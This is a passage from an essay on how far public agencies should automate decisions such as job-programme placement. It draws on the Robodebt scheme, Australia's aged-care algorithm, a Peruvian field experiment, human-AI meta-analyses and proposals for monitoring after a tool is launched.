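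Britain has moved the other way, permitting solely automated decisions much more widely than before. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines these as decisions without meaningful human involvement, and tells organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling when they judge that involvement. People must be told about such decisions and be able to contest them and ask for a person to step in. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. British agencies therefore have less reason either to pretend that a person decides or to make sure that one does.

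### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Of the 41 laws, proposals and official documents he examined, twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

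His argument has two steps. He first claims that people can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they often follow the wrong recommendations and override the right ones. In one of his examples, police in London judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. In another, American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail.

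A safeguard that doesn't work can still make a tool look acceptable. Allegheny County defended its child-protection score partly by saying its staff were willing to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing on the grounds that judges could decide how much weight to give them. Green argues that if the human check is weak, such assurances give agencies a false sense of security and shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto the employee who failed to stop it. In Poland, the blame would have fallen on caseworkers who had four minutes for each person.

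The best reply to the first step is that people are not always bad at oversight, as Allegheny shows. Green mentions the faulty-score study but counters it with other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. The later Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills is harder to dismiss because it was randomised, although the gains it found were only just significant.

Much of Green's evidence also shows that judges using an algorithm do worse than the algorithm would alone, but an agency faces a different question, because the judges might still do better with the algorithm than they did without it. If unaided caseworkers make 30 mistakes in 100 cases, the algorithm alone makes 20, and caseworkers using the algorithm make 25, the overrides are harmful on balance, but introducing the tool as advice has still prevented five mistakes.

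This reply weakens the claim that oversight fails in general, but it doesn't justify laws that assume oversight works. Oversight seems to have worked in Allegheny because staff had their own information and the experience to use it, and a law that merely requires a person in the process guarantees neither. Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before using the tool.

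That would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency, since only the agency can run the necessary tests. But a strict version could be impossible to satisfy, because the best evidence on how caseworkers use a tool comes from letting some of them use it. An agency that needed this evidence before any use could never collect it. A limited trial with a control group and a fixed end date would avoid this problem if the approval covered only the trial and the agency had to apply again with the results.

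## Choosing how much to automate

An office that has estimated the effects of its options still has to choose one. In the earlier example with 1,000 jobseekers, long-term unemployment was 38.25% under an automated rule that reserved all 250 course places for high-risk people, and 39.2% when caseworkers followed the algorithm's advice for half of the places. But if the course helps only people without a job lead, long-term unemployment with advised caseworkers could range from 36% to 40.5%, depending on whom they choose.

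The office can narrow down how much to automate by asking, in order, whether the score predicts what the policy aims at, whether staff know useful things that aren't in the data, whether the office can reverse its mistakes, and whether the law permits automation. If the first answer is no, the office shouldn't rely on the score, with or without a caseworker. The legal question comes last because being allowed to automate doesn't give the office a reason to do so.

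### What the score measures

A risk score suits an office that wants to phone the people at highest risk first, but not one that wants to give course places to those who would benefit most.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly an agency can go wrong by automating a calculation that measures the wrong thing. From 2015, the Department of Human Services searched for welfare recipients it might have overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the department averaged their annual income from tax data over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and claimed benefits in the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives him A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

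*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for an inquiry, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion across about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission also called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. The original fault was the formula, since employees applying it by hand would have raised the same false debts. But automation let the department repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times without anyone checking a payslip.

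A newer Australian system has a less obvious version of this problem. Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much support older people get at home, at eight levels worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers but can't change the result. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, there is no public evidence that anyone tested whether the assessments predict the services people need. The designers relied on experts' estimates instead. The government removed overrides to make the results consistent. Two people with the same answers now get the same level, but that level could be wrong for both.

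### What staff know

A field experiment in Peru measured what happened when an agency took discretion away completely. It tested how the agency assigned work to staff, not how it assigned services to clients, so it provides no direct evidence on who should get a course. But it is a rare randomised comparison of a rule with human choice.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against firms. The agency's algorithm drew up lists of cases based on their complexity, deadlines and how long each step should take. The researchers randomly assigned 56 analysts to receive the algorithm's lists and another 39 to receive cases chosen by managers. All 1,405 cases came from the same pool.

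By the end of 2023, the analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those the algorithm assigned. (The paper reports 40.4% for the managers' cases, but its tables show that this is the average for both groups.) After adjusting for differences between cases and between analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered the completion rate by 5.0 percentage points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Adjusting only for economic sector gives a drop of 4.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. They detected no difference in fines or appeals.

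They think managers did better by matching difficult cases to capable people. When managers assigned cases, those given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to other analysts. With the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points. In one analysis, nearly all the loss came from complex cases, but this result too is significant only at the 10% level, and another check in the same paper found no significant difference.

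Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to tacit knowledge, but the agency's personnel data include years of experience. The algorithm could have used them if the agency hadn't run it in June, before hiring 34 of the analysts. So the managers' advantage may have come more from the algorithm's lack of recorded data than from their private information. The experiment may also overstate how well managers usually do, because they had fewer people than usual to assign and could take more care over each. The agency also cancelled seven of the managers' 46 lists but only two of the algorithm's 58, which could have made the groups less comparable.

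The agency also displayed suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points, again significant only at the 10% level. These dates were a form of advice, and they seem to have helped without taking decisions away from anyone. The experiment didn't test the most relevant alternative, showing managers the algorithm's lists and letting them make changes.

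Laboratory studies offer a broader, if more artificial, comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on which of the two was better:

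| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

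The Swedish caseworkers fit the second pattern, since they overrode a tool that was better than they were at finding people who needed help. But an office shouldn't rely much on the averages, because results varied enormously between experiments and many participants were students or online workers rather than people doing their own jobs. The comparison also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because luck tends to inflate the better of two noisy scores.

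Participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and in the others they did worse (−0.17). The difference was larger where the AI also gave explanations (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments varied feedback at random, and even the overall difference is uncertain, so the benefit of feedback is promising but not established.

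Caseworkers never see how a client would have fared under a different decision, but an office could at least send them regular results for their former clients, alongside the tool's predictions.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

The harder a mistake is to reverse, the stronger the case for having a person review the decision before it takes effect. If the office doesn't phone Nadia when it should, it can phone her tomorrow. If it refuses her a place on the course, she may get one in three months, but she will have lost that time. If an investigation comes too late to protect a child, nothing can make up for the delay.

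Appeals help only if people use them and somebody has the power to correct the result. In the Australian home-care system, an error of one level is worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, and people often don't know why they got the level they did. About 800 people had asked for a review when the Hindustan Times article appeared, but we can't infer the number of errors from this, because some people will have accepted a wrong result. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and high charges among the reasons why the programme too often speeds up people's decline. Giving someone a higher level of support a year later doesn't reverse this decline.

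In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman called for a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). That would catch some errors, but ordinary errors also matter to the people they affect.

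The law may still rule out an option that passes the first three tests, because EU law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. An agency can also misunderstand its own rules. The Ombudsman found that the Australian health department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created for the algorithm, and might still not understand them.

An employment office can choose a different level of automation for each kind of decision. The order of first phone calls is a good candidate for automation, because a risk score predicts roughly what the office wants to know and a late call is easy to put right. Assigning places on a course is a weaker candidate unless the office has sound estimates of treatment effects. Stopping somebody's benefit is the worst candidate, because a mistake can leave a person without rent money long before an appeal succeeds.

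### Consistency against judgement

A fixed rule treats people with the same record alike. In Sweden, some caseworkers sent 3% of people to a programme and others sent 29%. Some of that spread is chance, but a system is hard to defend if a jobseeker's odds of getting help depend on her caseworker. A rule can also produce a decision on the day a jobseeker registers, and the caseworker can use the time saved to help her apply for jobs.

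The strongest argument for automation, though, is that agencies have often assumed, without checking, that their staff choose well. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* found that Swiss caseworkers did marginally better than random assignment in one sample and about the same in another. Most of the Swedish caseworkers and American bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. An office that wants to keep discretion should be able to explain what it gains by doing so.

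An office that leaves the final decision to caseworkers may benefit from facts they know but nobody records, such as Ana's mornings at the dialysis clinic. The office could add a question about availability to its form, but it can't foresee every such fact.

Discretion also lets an office pursue several goals without fixing how much each one counts. A caseworker can weigh one person's need against another's likely benefit without putting a number on the trade-off, whereas a rule requires somebody to choose one. But people can publicly challenge aeight only if it is published, and a caseworker's private weight may differ from a colleague's.

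A better reason for keeping a person involved is that it makes decisions easier to contest. Nadia can tell a caseworker about the supplier and ask him to reconsider. Under a fixed rule, she can only complain that the office recorded a fact wrongly or broke its own rule, and neither complaint would cover the supplier.

For job placement, the losses from caseworkers' overrides are better documented than the gains from their private information. But the Swedish study mostly judged caseworkers by employment within six months, and private information is hard to find in records. An office that hasn't run its own test should probably start with advice, and treat it as a trial rather than a permanent compromise.

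### Automating only the clear cases

An office could automate only some decisions, letting a rule decide cases with very high or very low scores and sending the rest to caseworkers. Suppose the office wants to give an early interview to people who would otherwise become long-term unemployed, and counts a decision as wrong if it misses such a person or interviews someone who would have found work anyway.

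| Risk score | People | Wrong decisions by the rule | Wrong decisions by caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% or above 80% | 700 | 56 (8%) | 84 (12%) |
| 20% to 80% | 300 | 120 (40%) | 90 (30%) |

The rule alone makes 176 mistakes and caseworkers alone make 174. If the rule decides the clear cases and caseworkers decide the uncertain ones, the total falls to 146. Caseworkers also have more time for each case. If they used to spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, the same hundred hours now allow twenty minutes for each of the 300 uncertain ones. If the extra time cut their error rate on these cases from 30% to 25%, the total number of mistakes would fall to 131.

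The mixed design reduces mistakes only if caseworkers do better than the rule in the middle band. A score near 50% doesn't guarantee this, because it means only that the model can't predict the outcome, and perhaps nobody can. If caseworkers got 45% of these cases wrong, the mixed design would result in 191 mistakes, more than the rule alone. The office should therefore randomly send some cases from each band to caseworkers and some to the rule, and draw the boundaries where the results differ.

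Private information can also turn up in cases that look clear. For example, Nadia might have a score of 85% but also a job waiting in the spring. An office can let jobseekers and caseworkers ask for a review of an automated decision, as long as it counts the requests, because it is back to ordinary overrides if staff remove half of the clear cases from automation.

Another version automates only favourable decisions and leaves every refusal to a person. This works for early interviews, because adding one takes few resources. It works less well for a course with twelve places, because each automatic yes leaves fewer places for others. The office would have to reserve some places for people whose cases caseworkers have not yet seen.

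There is little direct evidence on such designs. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work between people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination did better than either alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87.

### Better targeting or more places

Money spent on a better tool could instead pay for more places. In the example with 1,000 jobseekers, 250 evenly spread places prevent 18 cases of long-term unemployment, and reserving them for high-risk people prevents 37.5. To prevent as many without targeting, the office would need about 521 places, or 271 more. If a place costs €2,000, targeting is worth about €540,000 a year, or half that if caseworkers follow the advice for only half of the places.

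Targeting also changes how many cases an extra place prevents. When places are spread evenly, an extra place prevents 0.07 cases on average. With targeting, it prevents 0.15 until all 400 high-risk people have a place and 0.02 after that, so the advantage of targeting then shrinks, reaching zero when there is a place for everybody.

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, turn this into a general method. They calculate V, the best result an agency could achieve, for many combinations of capacity and data. If the agency is spending its budget well, and could spend more or less on either, then

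(gain in V from one more place) / (gain in V from one more unit of data) = (cost of a place) / (cost of a unit of data).

If the left side is larger, the agency should move money from data to places.

They applied the method to a 2% sample of German labour-market records, simulating an office whose caseworkers give priority to people at risk of long-term unemployment. They sorted the available data into five groups and added the most useful first. Most of the gain came from one group, the data on people's past dealings with the employment agency. If collecting each group costs as much as serving another 5% of jobseekers, an office with few places should collect the most informative data first and then spend on capacity. These costs are invented for illustration, so an office would have to use its own.

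The German calculation counts how many high-risk people the office reaches, not how many it helps. Karl counts as a success once he gets attention, even if it does nothing for him. A different goal could change the conclusion, as it did when Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied cash transfers in Ethiopia. They compared two goals using the same survey of 4,694 households and the same assumed costs of $13 to interview a household and $100 to pay it. If the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, interviews and payments should grow together as the budget grows. If gains to the very poorest count for more, much of the early budget should go to interviews.

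Adding places also helps only if the programmes work. When Zezulka and Genin simulated five times as many places in Switzerland, the improvement came mainly from expanding the small, effective courses. Expanding only job search by the same factor would probably have done harm.

### Monitoring after the launch

An automated rule removes the evidence the office would need to check it. If every high-risk person gets the course and no low-risk person does, the office soon has no records of comparable people who were treated differently. It can't tell whether the course still works, or whether low-risk people have begun to benefit from it.

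It can avoid this by continuing to assign some places by lot. To detect a 15-point effect among high-risk people, it needs about 170 people with the course and 170 without. An office that draws lots for 25 places a year would take almost seven years to reach that number, but twenty such offices together could reach it in about four months, plus the year it takes to observe the outcomes. A few random places should also go to people the rule would normally exclude. In the example, giving ten places to low-risk people instead of high-risk people would cause about one extra case of long-term unemployment a year, which is a small harm in return for finding out whether the rule is still right.

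With a decision-support tool, the office should log each recommendation, the model version that produced it, whether the caseworker opened it and what he decided. The log should also keep the original answers entered into the tool if someone changes them, because caseworkers can influence a score by changing the answers. Caseworkers should give a short reason for every override and for a random sample of the recommendations they accept, so that agreeing isn't always less work than overriding.

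People outside the agency also need to be able to examine and challenge automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by these decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments explain the process in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Three years later, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not implemented the recommendations on transparency, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

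The office should repeat its estimates whenever it changes the model, the programmes or the number of places. It should also repeat them at least once a year, since caseworkers may come to trust the tool more or less over time. A permanent control group makes this much easier than a single evaluation, which may describe a tool that the agency has already replaced, as Rambjer's did in Sweden. Before the launch, the office should decide which result would make it withdraw the tool.
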